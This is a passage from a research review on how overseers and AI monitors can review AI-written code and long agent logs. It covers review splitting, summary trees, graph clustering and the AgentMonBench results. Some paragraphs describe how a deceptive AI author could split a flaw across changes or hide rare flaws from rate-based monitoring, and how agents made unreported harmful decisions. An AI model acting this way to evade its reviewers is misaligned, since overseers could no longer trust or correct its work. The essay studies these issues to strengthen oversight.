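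Kumar thinks the models had trouble focusing on the changed lines. The contrast with OpenAI's result may also come from who chose the context. Kumar's models received a fixed selection, while OpenAI's reviewer could open files to check a suspected problem and run the code. The two tests differ in too many other ways to settle this. But if choosing matters, overseers who can ask for what they need will do better than overseers given background prepared in advance.

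### Splitting by concern

A team can also divide a review by having each reviewer check the same change for a different kind of fault. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system in which up to seven AI reviewers examine each change, with separate ones for security, performance, code quality, documentation, release management and company rules. Each can search the codebase and has instructions on what to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, doesn't report theoretical risks that require unlikely conditions. A coordinating model removes duplicates, drops weak findings and reads the code to check uncertain ones.

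Dividing the review by concern suits issues that span many files, such as password handling, because one security reviewer can follow them throughout the code. But a fault can also involve more than one concern. A change that speeds up a site by storing customers' pages for reuse might show one customer another's data. The performance reviewer would see a faster page, and the security reviewer would have to recognize that a change made for speed affects privacy.

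Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests (some were reviewed again after revisions), at an average cost of $1.19. It made about 1.2 findings per review, and engineers overrode it on 0.6% of the pull requests. Cloudflare doesn't estimate how many bugs the system missed, but says the reviewers struggle with effects on other systems. If a change alters an interface that three other systems use, a reviewer can point this out but can't confirm that all three have been updated. Giving every specialist the whole change doesn't help with this, because the other systems are outside the repository.

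It is also unclear whether the specialists are better than one reviewer with good instructions. Cloudflare had earlier tried a single model, but with what it calls a half-baked prompt, so the comparison is not fair. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) makes a fairer one between a system of 18 specialists and a single model that received all 18 sets of instructions at once. It also compares several agents that had one specialist tool each with one agent that had all the tools. The single reviewers did about as well as the teams, and sometimes better.

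All these systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and model judges scored the review comments on qualities such as clarity and accuracy but didn't count how many known bugs the comments caught. So the study doesn't show that specialists are useless on a hard security review, but it does suggest that dividing the questions may add cost without improving the review when one reviewer can take in the whole change. Cloudflare still has practical reasons to divide them, since it can use cheaper models for easier questions and run the reviews at the same time.

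### Defects that span files

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the odds of AI reviewers catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when finding it required knowing the project, checking other files or running the program. The reviewers also did worse on large changes and on those that mixed source code, tests and settings.

Splitting a change into smaller, more uniform parts makes each part easier to review, but a bug that was visible in the original diff may not be visible in any one part.

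Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight current models on 265 real changes that had introduced security flaws into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models could read the whole repository and got credit only if they explained what caused the flaw. The best model did so for 78% of the changes and the worst for 33%. One flaw was in Wasmtime, which runs untrusted programs in isolation. The change made a function expect table positions counted in one way, but an unedited caller still supplied positions counted in another, so the diff alone did not reveal the flaw.

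The eight models together left 23 of the flaws unexplained, even though they could open any file. To find a flaw like the one in Wasmtime, a reviewer needs access to the other parts and also has to realize which parts belong together.

In 68% of the misses, the reviewer reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. This is especially dangerous when one overseer combines reports from others. A coordinator might read "this function may access the wrong memory", see that the author has added a check, and close the matter even though the mismatch between the function and its caller remains. Reviewers should therefore report how a fault happens as well as where it is, so that someone can test whether the repair removes it.

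### From reviewing colleagues to overseeing AI

Code reviewers usually know the program they are reviewing. Of the 28 developers in di Biase and colleagues' experiment, twelve had prior knowledge of the game, and all had worked on it before reviewing. A reviewer who knows a system can supply many cross-links from memory ("billing also uses this function"). An overseer who receives part of a codebase that agents wrote last week has no such memory.

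Software can replace some of this knowledge. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues told some of their 48 participants how experienced each change's author was and how often the affected files and methods had had bugs. These participants found significantly more bugs than the others. This result is more encouraging than the one di Biase and colleagues got from splitting, though the two experiments used different programs and tasks. But the information came from years of project history, which new code doesn't have, and an AI author's past record may be a poor guide after its developers replace the model.

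Reviewers also generally assume that the author is trying to help. Most of the evidence above concerns honest mistakes, including the security flaws that Yang and colleagues collected. An author who wanted to hide a flaw could split it across several changes. One small change might remove a check from a database function, with the correct explanation that every caller already makes the same check. A month later, another change might add a caller that doesn't make the check. Each would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only that change.

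Descriptions can mislead reviewers too. Jiang and colleagues saw an agent repeatedly reconsider a correct repair because it conflicted with a misleading message attached to an earlier change. Yang and colleagues cite research in which persuasive descriptions biased language models' security reviews. This is a problem for tools that group edits by purpose, because an author's description is one of the easiest places to find that purpose. When the author might be untrustworthy, an overseer should check the groups against the links in the code and have related changes reviewed together, even if the author submitted them months apart.

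*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of AI-written code has become a formality, because people approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. It proposes having an independent agent review the code, with people involved only when the agent is uncertain or the risk is high. This would solve the problem of human attention, but it depends on the reviewer being independent of the agent that wrote the code. OpenAI's coding agent and reviewer are the same underlying model, and Trębacz warned that the model could learn to write code with problems that its own reviewer doesn't catch. People had already begun to treat the reviewer's approval as a sign that code was safe.

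OpenAI watches for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in AI-written and human-written code, and found it similarly effective on both. That comparison could reveal a general decline in the reviewer's performance, but it would miss a model that hid one serious flaw in every ten thousand changes and didn't hide its ordinary mistakes, because the overall rates would hardly change.

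## Can software build a hierarchy for material that has none?

The tools that untangle code changes sort a few dozen edits, but researchers have built similar tools for whole codebases and for collections of thousands of documents. Most work the same way. The software cuts the material into small items, then either links related items in a graph or gives each item a *vector*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It groups items that are closely linked or have similar vectors, and a language model summarizes each group. The summaries become the items for another round, until there are few enough for one person to read.

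Most of these tools are built to answer questions about text. The usual alternative is *plain search*, which finds the passages closest in meaning to a question and gives them to a language model.

### Grouping passages by meaning

Wu and colleagues' book tree joined only neighboring passages. *RAPTOR* (Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can miss links between distant passages, and groups passages by meaning instead.

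RAPTOR splits the text into passages of about 100 tokens without breaking sentences, and computes a vector for each. Distances between vectors with many dimensions can be misleading, so it reduces the number of dimensions before comparing them. It then models the groups as overlapping bell-shaped distributions and estimates how likely each passage is to belong to each group. A passage about both a wedding and a debt can therefore join two groups. RAPTOR chooses the number of groups with a formula that favors a close fit and counts against extra groups. It finds broad groups first, then smaller ones within them, and splits any group that is too long to summarize. In the experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries. The groups averaged 6.7 items, and the summaries were about 28% as long as the text they covered. RAPTOR then computes vectors for the summaries and repeats the process.

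To answer a question, RAPTOR picks the passages and summaries closest to it in meaning, regardless of their level. Sarthi and colleagues asked how Cinderella finds a happy ending. Plain search returned passages mostly about her transformation, and GPT-4's reply was that they didn't show how the story ended. RAPTOR returned a summary that included the Prince's search for the owner of the slipper.

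But grouping by meaning contributed little to RAPTOR's scores. When Sarthi and colleagues instead put neighboring passages into groups of seven, accuracy on a set of reading questions fell from 56.6% to 55.8%. The texts were articles of about 5,000 tokens with an ordinary reading order, so neighboring passages were often related. Grouping by meaning might help more with material that has no such order, which this comparison didn't include.

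### Grouping the people and things in a text

GraphRAG, which Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft presented in *From Local to Global*, first builds a graph. A language model reads the documents in 600-token chunks and lists the important *entities* (such as people, places and organizations), the relationships between them, and factual claims about them. For example, it would extract two companies from a story about a chipmaker, along with the fact that one used to own the other. The software merges mentions with the same name and gives more weight to relationships the model found more often. In a codebase, the entities could be functions, files and database tables.

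A clustering algorithm called Leiden then splits the graph into *communities* of closely linked entities, and keeps splitting those until it can't divide them further. At each level, every entity belongs to exactly one community. A model summarizes the smallest communities from the descriptions of their entities and links. It does the same for larger communities if the descriptions fit within its limit, which was 8,000 tokens in the experiments. If they don't fit, the summaries of smaller communities replace some of the descriptions.

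When someone asks a question, GraphRAG shuffles the summaries from one level and divides them among many model calls. Each call writes a partial answer and rates how helpful it is, from 0 to 100. The system discards answers rated 0, and a final call combines as many of the rest as fit within its input limit, starting with the most helpful.

Edge and colleagues tested GraphRAG on about a million tokens of podcast transcripts and a larger set of news articles, using broad questions such as how guests saw the effect of privacy laws. The 34 summaries at the top of the podcast tree were together 2.6% as long as the transcripts. A model rated GraphRAG's answers more comprehensive than those of plain search in 72% to 83% of podcast comparisons.

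Edge and colleagues also tested a version without the graph, which shuffled the original text and divided it among model calls in the same way. Judges slightly preferred the answers built from most levels of the graph, but the number of separate facts in each answer did not differ significantly. Answers averaged 31 to 35 facts with or without the graph, compared with 25 to 27 for plain search. So most of the improvement seems to have come from reading all the text, and the graph mainly reduced the computation needed. Answering from the top-level summaries took over 97% fewer tokens than going through the original text.

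### How well do these trees work?

Much of the early evidence came from language models that compared pairs of answers, and the length and order of the answers can easily change their verdicts. In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare two sets of answers from the same system. One set won 90% of the time because its answers were longer and came first. Zeng and colleagues then matched the answers' lengths, showed them in both orders, allowed ties and repeated each comparison. LightRAG, another graph-based system, had reportedly beaten plain search on 66.7% of questions about agriculture textbooks. Under the new procedure it won 39.1%, fewer than plain search. Microsoft's GraphRAG stayed modestly ahead of plain search, and the graph systems generally did better on larger collections. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) also averaged results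 over both orders, and the community summaries still produced more varied answers.

Tests with known answers have had mixed results. RAPTOR did exceptionally well on complex questions in *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (2025). However, in *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents*, Singh and Weems (2026) found that it was not significantly more accurate than plain search at finding the right chapter for 113 questions about five books. RAPTOR succeeded on 84.1% of the questions and plain search on 80.5%, but a smaller share of the text RAPTOR returned came from the right chapter. RAPTOR had seemed to reach 94.7% when the researchers credited a summary with every chapter it covered.

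Singh and Weems built a two-level system around novels' existing chapters. On 60 full novels it scored 55.7%, about the same as plain search at 56.8%. It was slightly better at counting how often something happened and 8.6 points worse on questions about setting, though the researchers didn't test whether these two differences were significant. An overseer's search for one suspicious line is more like answering a question about setting than counting events.

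Building a tree can also take a lot of computation. *Realize What Matters* (2026) used passages of about 2,000 tokens because RAPTOR's usual 100-token passages would have produced about 10,000 leaves for a single example and required thousands of summaries. Updating the tree takes further computation. Singh and Weems could reuse at least 94% of their vectors after realistic edits because they kept the existing chapters, whereas RAPTOR has to regroup and summarize again, which would be a nuisance in a codebase that changes every hour.

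All these tests used questions about the content of a text. None of the tests required finding a fault in the text, so they are only indirect evidence about oversight.

### What makes one split better than another?

Algorithms such as Leiden look for a split with high *modularity*, usually written as:

Q = Σ_c [L_c/m − (d_c/2m)²]

Here *m* is the number of links in the graph, L_c is the number inside group *c*, and d_c is the total number of link ends attached to the group's members. The first term is the share of links inside the group. The second is the share you would expect there if the links were placed at random but each item kept the same number of links. Putting everything in one group gives a score of 0.

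Suppose two files have three functions each. Within each file every function is linked to the other two, and one link joins the files. There are seven links, and each file has three internal links and seven link ends. Splitting by file gives:

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] ≈ 0.36

Moving one of the two functions that join the files into the other group lowers the score to 0.12. There is a clear best split, and a good algorithm will find it.

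Suppose six functions form a ring, each calling the next. The ring has six links, and each function has two link ends. Two groups of three neighbors score 2 × [2/6 − (6/12)²] = 1/6. Three pairs of neighbors score 3 × [1/6 − (4/12)²], which is also 1/6. There are three ways to divide the ring into threes and two ways to divide it into pairs, so five splits tie for the best score. The algorithm returns one of them, and its output looks as definite as it did for the two files. Two of the five splits cut any given link, so whether an overseer sees both ends of a faulty call depends on how the algorithm breaks ties.

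Different splits of a large graph rarely tie exactly, but they often come close. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, considered a network of equally large groups with few links between them. If it has 20 groups, merging two of them lowers *Q* by at most 0.005, and there are at least 2^19 (about half a million) ways to combine neighboring groups. The problem gets worse as the number of groups grows. They also compared high-scoring splits of a bacterium's metabolic network, which had 482 nodes. Almost half of the disagreement was about which nodes belonged to the two largest groups, so the splits differed in more than a few nodes at the edges.

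A grouping with high modularity can also hide small groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy's *Resolution limit in community detection* describes a ring of 30 clusters, each with five fully linked items and a single link to each neighboring cluster. Keeping the clusters separate gives a modularity of 0.876, but joining them in pairs gives 0.888. If two equally small clusters have one link to each other and one each to the rest of the network, merging them raises modularity when each has fewer than about √(m/2) internal links, where m is the total number of links in the network. In a codebase with 20,000 links, that threshold is about 100, so a compact password module could be merged with a neighbor.

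Fortunato and Barthélemy found high-scoring splits of five real networks, with 61 groups in total. When they ran the same search inside each group, they found 239 smaller groups. GraphRAG's repeated splitting may therefore recover small groups lower in the tree, although summaries higher in the tree will still describe them as one group.

Hossain and Sarıyüce (2026), in *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG*, ran Leiden ten times on each of three graphs, changing only the random seed. The groupings agreed closely, with an average score of 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. But the entities that the system retrieved overlapped by only 73% from run to run. On the podcast graph, the largest group ranged from 780 to 1,069 members across runs.

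They solve this by building groups from *k-cores*, which are what remains after repeatedly removing every item with fewer than *k* links. Judges usually preferred the resulting answers by a small margin. The method also always gives the same result for the same graph, which makes the tree easier to audit. However, Good and colleagues warn that algorithms that always return one split can hide how many others were nearly as good. The k-core method avoids modularity, but it still gives an overseer only one of many reasonable groupings.

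Some networks do have a stable structure. *A Graph Approach to the Academic Publishing Network* (2026) compared two algorithms on a co-authorship network of 96,414 researchers. The algorithms found 11,289 and 11,294 groups, both with a modularity of 0.953, and the largest groups matched real research fields. The study calls the two results practically identical, but their agreement was 0.764 on the scale that Hossain and Sarıyüce used. This is lower than the 0.94 between runs of Leiden, though changing the algorithm is a harsher test than changing the seed. This much disagreement hardly matters for a map of research fields, but it could matter a great deal if each group went to a different overseer.

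The choice of algorithm and settings can matter more than the seed. *post-graph-rag* (2026) reports that, in a graph of 428 entities from Wikipedia, the largest group held 35% of the entities with one simple algorithm, 21% with Leiden, and 17% with Leiden set to prefer smaller groups. A group that covers a third of the graph is relevant to almost every question, so it is of little use as a part.

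### Recovering the structure of software

Software engineers have worked on the same problem for decades under the name *architecture recovery*. A tool groups a program's files into components, and researchers compare the groups with a structure that experts have drawn up. The most common measure, MoJoFM, counts the fewest operations needed to turn the tool's grouping *A* into the experts' grouping *B*, where each operation moves one file or joins two groups:

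MoJoFM = (1 − mno(A, B) / max mno(∀A, B)) × 100%

Here mno is that smallest number of operations, and the denominator is its value for the worst possible grouping. A perfect match scores 100%.

According to *Software Architecture Recovery with Information Fusion* (2023), this measure favors many small groups because joining them takes few operations. Suppose experts divide 100 files into two components of 50, and a tool divides each component into ten groups of five. Joining the groups into the experts' two components takes 18 operations, while the worst grouping needs 98, so the tool scores 82%. But each file shares a group with only four of the 49 others in its component. An overseer who received one of these groups would miss most of the links that the experts considered important. A structure very different from the experts' can also get a respectable score on a2a, another common measure.

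The older tools did poorly even by such measures. In 2013, Joshua Garcia, Igor Ivkovic and Nenad Medvidovic compared six of them on eight architectures that experts had checked and found that even the best had surprisingly low accuracy.

Language models can add information about what the code is for, which older tools could only infer from words and links. *Semantic-Enhanced Automatic Refinement of Architecture Recovery Results Using LLMs* (2026) uses a model to revise the groups another tool produced. Pan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ArchAgent*, combine a conventional program that extracts dependencies with a model that describes the architecture. They found that the model's results were more accurate when it was given the dependencies as well as the code.

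It is hard to tell how far this progress extends because researchers have few correct answers to test against. For the refinement study, they tried to gather every project with a published expert structure and found nine, including Chromium and Hadoop. Even a tool that matched the experts perfectly could spread a cross-cutting concern, such as password handling, across ten components.

### Restoring a lost order

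If an artifact has a hidden order, like the shuffled copy of *Alice*, software could try to restore it before anyone builds a tree. Researchers test a small version of this by shuffling the sentences of a short text. *Is Everything in Order?* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Brahman and Chaturvedi, 2021) labels each shuffled sentence with a marker and trains a language model to output the markers in the right order. The model achieved the best results up to then on seven datasets.

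They report two measures. The perfect match ratio is the share of texts that the model restores exactly. Kendall's tau is the number of sentence pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If a model swaps only the last two of four sentences, five pairs are right and one is wrong, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. That score is fairly good, but if the two sentences describe a manager approving a payment and an agent then sending it, the restored text puts the payment before the approval.

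Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, note that shuffled sentences often have several valid orders, which makes it hard to score a model's reordering automatically. They therefore tested models on fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each of which has only one accepted order. This makes the scoring exact, but the expressions are much shorter than a book or a log. Singh and Weems report a negative result on inferring chapter boundaries from meaning, a task that should be easier than restoring order. Logs tend to include times and agents' names, which software can use as well as the words.

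### What disappears from the tree

GraphRAG's way of filling a summary is risky for an overseer. It adds descriptions of the links in a community until it runs out of space, starting with the links whose two entities have the most connections in total. In the case of the three agents who exported customer records and uploaded them to an outside address, the address appears once and has one link, to a file that few other entries mention. In a crowded community, that link would rank near the bottom and could easily be left out. Even if it reached a summary, it could still be dropped later, when the system keeps only the partial answers it rates most helpful.

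The usual evaluations might not reveal such a loss. To save money, Hossain and Sarıyüce kept only 60% of a graph's links, also favoring well-connected entities. When judges compared the answers with those from ordinary GraphRAG, the reduced version won between 46% and 55% of the decided comparisons on comprehensiveness. The saving is worthwhile for someone who wants the main themes of a podcast, but an overseer should worry that removing 40% of the links has so little effect on the score.

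Overseers also can't rely on a model to identify which groups deserve attention. In the *post-graph-rag* tests, Llama-3.3-70B gave every community an importance rating of 8.0. Stronger models used three to six different ratings, which is still coarse.

Grouping by topic can also separate a cause from its effect. In the personnel database, the line that increased `NCHNGE` was in the routine for deleting records, and the line that explained it was in the code for saving the file. A system that groups code by meaning might well put deleting with restoring and saving with loading. A graph that included the variable would connect the two lines, but splitting the graph could still separate them. In the example of the two files, the split with the highest modularity cuts only the call that links the files, and if the fault is in that call, the split hides it.

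### Remedies

One remedy is to let groups overlap, as RAPTOR does, but the evidence that this helps is weak. *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* also tested a version of RAPTOR that puts each passage in only one group, and that version did as well as the original or better. Overlap could still matter more for oversight, since it makes one overseer more likely to see both ends of some cross-links. But the groups would have to be chosen to include the links that matter, and two groups chosen by topic may both leave out the relevant line.

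Another option is to build several hierarchies. The ring of six functions can be split into pairs in two ways. Each way cuts three of the six links, but together they keep all six. Good and colleagues suggest combining information from many high-scoring splits, but warn that it is hard to collect a fair sample of them. It would take less work to run the algorithm a few times and note which items change groups. Their places in the tree are the most arbitrary, so more than one overseer should see them. None of these studies tested whether readers find more faults when they use two hierarchies instead of one.

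There is more evidence for keeping the original text available. Ou and Lapata got better results from their trees when they passed source text upward, and *SPD-RAG* (2026) adopts their method for merging reports from separate documents. RAPTOR keeps every original passage alongside the summaries. On one story, it answered 57.9% of the questions correctly from the passages alone and 73.7% using all three levels, though a single story is weak evidence. GraphRAG attaches references to its claims, and Hossain and Sarıyüce found that the cited material supported about 89% of those claims. Such references help an overseer catch invented statements, which Sarthi and colleagues found in 6 of 150 summaries, but they don't show what a summary left out.

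An overseer could also treat the tree mainly as a table of contents. *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries* (2026) found that a summary tree can help mainly by guiding the search, while the text of the summaries adds little. Its system, which uses no model-written summaries, significantly beat a version of RAPTOR that used extracted sentences in two settings of a reading test, and tied with the best plain search, which matched both words and meanings. This is encouraging, because an overseer who opens the original passages is less exposed to mistakes in the summaries. But they still have to choose which branches to open, and a label such as "monthly customer reports" gives them little reason to look for an upload to an outside address.

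## Can agent logs be regrouped so that an overseer can follow them?

Software has more to work with in an agent log than in most collections of documents, because a log often records which files and results each step used. But most logs list events by time, which separates steps that belong together. Suppose two agents, A and B, are analyzing a survey about a new bus route:

| Step | Agent | Event |
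|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Opens `survey.csv`, which has 4,000 rows, one per person |
| 2 | B | Lists the files in the reports folder |
| 3 | A | Deletes the 1,100 people who gave no income and saves the rest as `clean.csv` |
| 4 | B | Installs a charting program |
| 5 | A | Renames the columns in `regions.csv` |
| 6 | B | Opens `clean.csv` and finds that 63% support the route |
| 7 | A | Deletes some temporary files |
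| 8 | B | Writes in the report that 63% of the people surveyed support the route |

The report is misleading because its figure leaves out more than a quarter of the people surveyed, and people who skip a question about income may well feel differently about buses. To notice this, an overseer has to connect steps 1, 3, 6 and 8, which in a real log might be separated by thousands of other steps. An overseer who reads only steps 1 to 4 sees ordinary data cleaning, and one who reads only steps 5 to 8 sees a percentage calculated from a file with a reassuring name. As with the exported customer records, dividing the log by agent doesn't help.

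### From time order to dependence

In 1978, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed a way to order events on several machines without relying on their clocks. One event *happened before* another if it came earlier on the same machine, or if it was the sending of a message and the other was the receipt of that message. If step 1 happened before step 3 and step 3 before step 6, then step 1 also happened before step 6. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, which means neither could have influenced the other.

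A file can act as a message. Agent A saved `clean.csv` in step 3 and agent B opened it in step 6, so step 3 happened before step 6. Steps 5 and 6 are concurrent, even though the log lists step 5 first. If an overseer wants to know where the figure in step 8 came from, the happened-before relation rules out steps 5 and 7. It doesn't rule out steps 2 and 4, because B did them earlier and they could in principle have affected its later work.

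A *provenance graph* narrows this down further by linking steps only when one used something that the other produced. *GRADE* (2026) points out that steps that ran in sequence but exchanged nothing get no link. An overseer who follows the links back from step 8 finds the steps they need, which are 6, 3 and 1. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes logs, which record what happened, from graphs, which record what depended on what.

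Raw logs rarely contain these links, so software has to reconstruct them. In *AgentTrails*, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) describe a program that first collects identifiers, such as file names and web addresses, from each result and adds an exact link whenever a later tool call mentions one. That would connect steps 3 and 6. Step 8 is harder to connect because it shares only the number 63% with step 6. The program stores weaker matches like this as candidates, and a language model then suggests changes to the graph. AgentTrails distinguishes exact links, candidates and the model's suggestions, so an overseer can tell which parts of a thread are guesswork. The team has labeled the 234 true links in ten logs, but had not finished its full evaluation when it described the system.

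A step can also depend on something it never used as input. B might have opened `clean.csv` only because `survey.csv` was locked. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also records the conditions that determined whether a step ran. Its method is meant to shorten an agent's own history while the agent works. When the program can't resolve a link, it marks the link as uncertain and keeps the affected text in full. Overseers would benefit from the same rule.

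Even a perfect graph may not divide a log into separate threads. If twenty agents all read one settings file, everything they produce traces back to it, and whoever edited that file belongs to all twenty threads.

### Searching a log for known evidence

*When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this structure helps. It used 2,000 questions about 1,207 agent logs, and the passages containing the answer to each question were marked. For each question, a search program could return at most 2,048 tokens, and it succeeded only if these included every marked passage. The agents' tasks were synthetic, but their tool calls really ran.

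When the program cut the whole log into equal windows, it succeeded on 53.6% of the questions. Leaving out the agents' messages and reasoning raised this to 58.8%, but the marked passages came only from tool inputs and outputs, so the removed text could never have counted. Making each tool input or output its own unit, and dividing only the long ones, raised success to 72.8%. A trained network that also used the links between units reached 78.4%.

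The largest gain came from splitting the log between records, which requires no knowledge of how the steps relate. The links mattered most for questions that needed several separate facts, where success rose from 50.2% to 63.0%, and made no detectable difference for questions about a single fact. The gain disappeared when the researchers reconnected the links at random, so the network was using the actual connections.

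The links helped when the evidence was two links apart in the graph, but Wang and colleagues found no detectable gain at three or more. This is a concern for oversight, since a harmful chain of actions can be much longer. The links also show only that a value from one step reappeared in another, which doesn't prove that the first step caused the second. And the program always had a question to guide its search, whereas an overseer of the survey would first have to suspect that someone had removed people from the data.

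### Finding decisions that need checking

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find such problems without being told where to look. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 cases each, and only the third uses logs.

*SpecGAP* deletes a few requirements from a description of what a codebase should do, then gives the code and the edited description to the model monitoring the work. The monitor must find behavior in the code that the description no longer covers. One deleted requirement specified how to score unanswered questions in a test of AI models, a choice that could reverse the models' ranking.

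In *SilentSwap*, the researchers keep the description complete but change five behaviors in the code. One change makes a program accept answers with a similar meaning when the description calls for an exact match. The project's existing tests still pass, so the monitor has to compare the code with the description.

*FeedbackTrace* takes real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done, and cuts each log just before the objection. The monitor must then name the decision the user most needs to check and cite one or two pieces of evidence. In one session, the agent's cleanup risked deleting saved data the user wanted to keep. The logs average about 54,000 tokens, and the longest has more than 326,000.

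The researchers compared ordinary access to the code or log with their Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. A program builds this graph without a language model, so no model can add an invented statement to it. For a log, the program first separates the agent's messages into paragraphs and pairs each tool call with its result. It then uses explicit clues, such as reply links and object identifiers, to group these pieces into *behaviors*, each made up of a user's demand, the agent's actions and its response. Finally, it groups the behaviors by task and links two tasks if one explicitly cites the other or directly follows it. The monitor reads the original text task by task, with each item's place in the log marked.

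For code, a behavior consists of a condition, an operation and a result, such as "if the answer is blank, skip it and return the score". The program groups behaviors by function and links functions that call each other or pass data. It ranks the files by how closely they match the description, and the monitor chooses which to open. The monitor then sees the functions that the description mentions, the functions directly linked to them and the matching passages of the description.

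This grouping might not solve the survey problem. If the user had asked A to clean the data and B to write the report, these would probably be separate tasks, and the graph would link them by content only if B's task explicitly cited A's.

Sun and colleagues used nine measures, all running from 0 to 1:

| Part | Measure | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Semantic F1 | Finding the deleted requirements without adding wrong ones (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) |
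| SpecGAP | Question quality | Asking questions that would settle the requirements found |
| SpecGAP | Localization F1 | Citing the right code for the deleted requirements, with the same balance of precision and recall |
| SilentSwap | Localization score | Overlap between the lines reported and the lines altered, averaged over the five changes |
| SilentSwap | Localization correctness | Locating all five changes (1), or three or four (0.5) |
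| SilentSwap | Change correctness | Explaining all five changes correctly (1), or four (0.5) |
| FeedbackTrace | Verification point alignment | Naming the right decision, its effect and what the user should confirm (1), or part of this (0.5) |
| FeedbackTrace | Evidence support score | Citing evidence that directly proves the whole point (1), or gives weaker support (0.5) |
| FeedbackTrace | Evidence hit rate | Citing at least one of the reference events |

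Two other language models scored the six measures that require judgment. The next table gives one main result for each kind of code task and two for the logs, first with ordinary access and then with the graph:

| Monitor | Semantic F1 | Localization score | Verification point alignment | Evidence hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.460 → 0.485 | 0.53 → 0.57 |
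| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.513 → 0.508 | 0.54 → 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.480 → 0.493 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.378 → 0.480 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.415 → 0.480 | 0.54 → 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.288 → 0.408 | 0.258 → 0.280 | 0.34 → 0.37 |
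| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.420 → 0.505 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.443 → 0.518 | 0.51 → 0.57 |

The graph clearly helped every monitor locate silently altered code, but it did less to help them explain the changes. GPT-5.6 Sol's localization score rose from 0.464 to 0.671, while its change correctness stayed at 0.598.

On real logs, the graph's effect on how well monitors named the right decision varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose by 0.102, GPT-5.6 Sol's rose by 0.013 and GPT-5.6 Terra's fell slightly. With 100 sessions and no significance tests, we can conclude very little from the smaller differences. The monitors also ran with their reasoning off or set to low, so these scores probably understate what the same models could do.

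Sun and colleagues then examined the failures of three monitors that used the graph. In every FeedbackTrace failure they examined, the monitor had the relevant events but failed to recognize which decision mattered or to describe it fully. Better grouping might still make such decisions easier to notice. On the altered code, where monitors chose which files to read, they had the relevant evidence in roughly 70% to 80% of the failures.

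The kind of structure also matters. Sun and colleagues adapted RepoGraph, an existing tool that maps which functions and classes contain or call others. Seven of the eight monitors were worse at finding the deleted requirements with RepoGraph than with ordinary access, and six were worse at locating altered code. Kimi K3's localization score fell from 0.555 to 0.406. A likely reason is that RepoGraph doesn't connect code to the description it should satisfy. Removing that connection from the researchers' own graph lowered the localization scores of the three monitors they tested by 0.150 to 0.208, more than removing the grouping into behaviors or the links between functions did.

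Every case in the main test contained a problem, so the researchers ran a separate test for false alarms, in which half of the cases contained no problem. With the graph, GLM-5.3 caught 54% of the sessions that needed attention, up from 46% without it, and wrongly flagged 16% of the others, down from 36%. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% but also flagged 84% of the harmless sessions, so many that an overseer would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

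FeedbackTrace is also limited as a test of oversight because its answers come from users' objections, so it includes only decisions that a user noticed. An overseer worries most about the choices that no user notices, and those may well be harder for a monitor to notice too.

### A tree of decisions for people

The monitors in AgentMonBench were models, but *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined what people need when they return to a long run they didn't watch. The team interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents worked for anything from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 when the design called for 2,000. Another caught a single wrong condition in the code that had invalidated an entire experiment, but only because the result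 looked suspicious to an expert.

The Atlas system displays an agent's run as a tree with the research goal at the root. Each node is one turn of the agent's work, and branches show which directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out. Clicking a node opens a card that describes what the agent did, how this was meant to serve the goal, and which papers, hypotheses or experiments resulted. A user can also trace a finding back to the decision that led to it.

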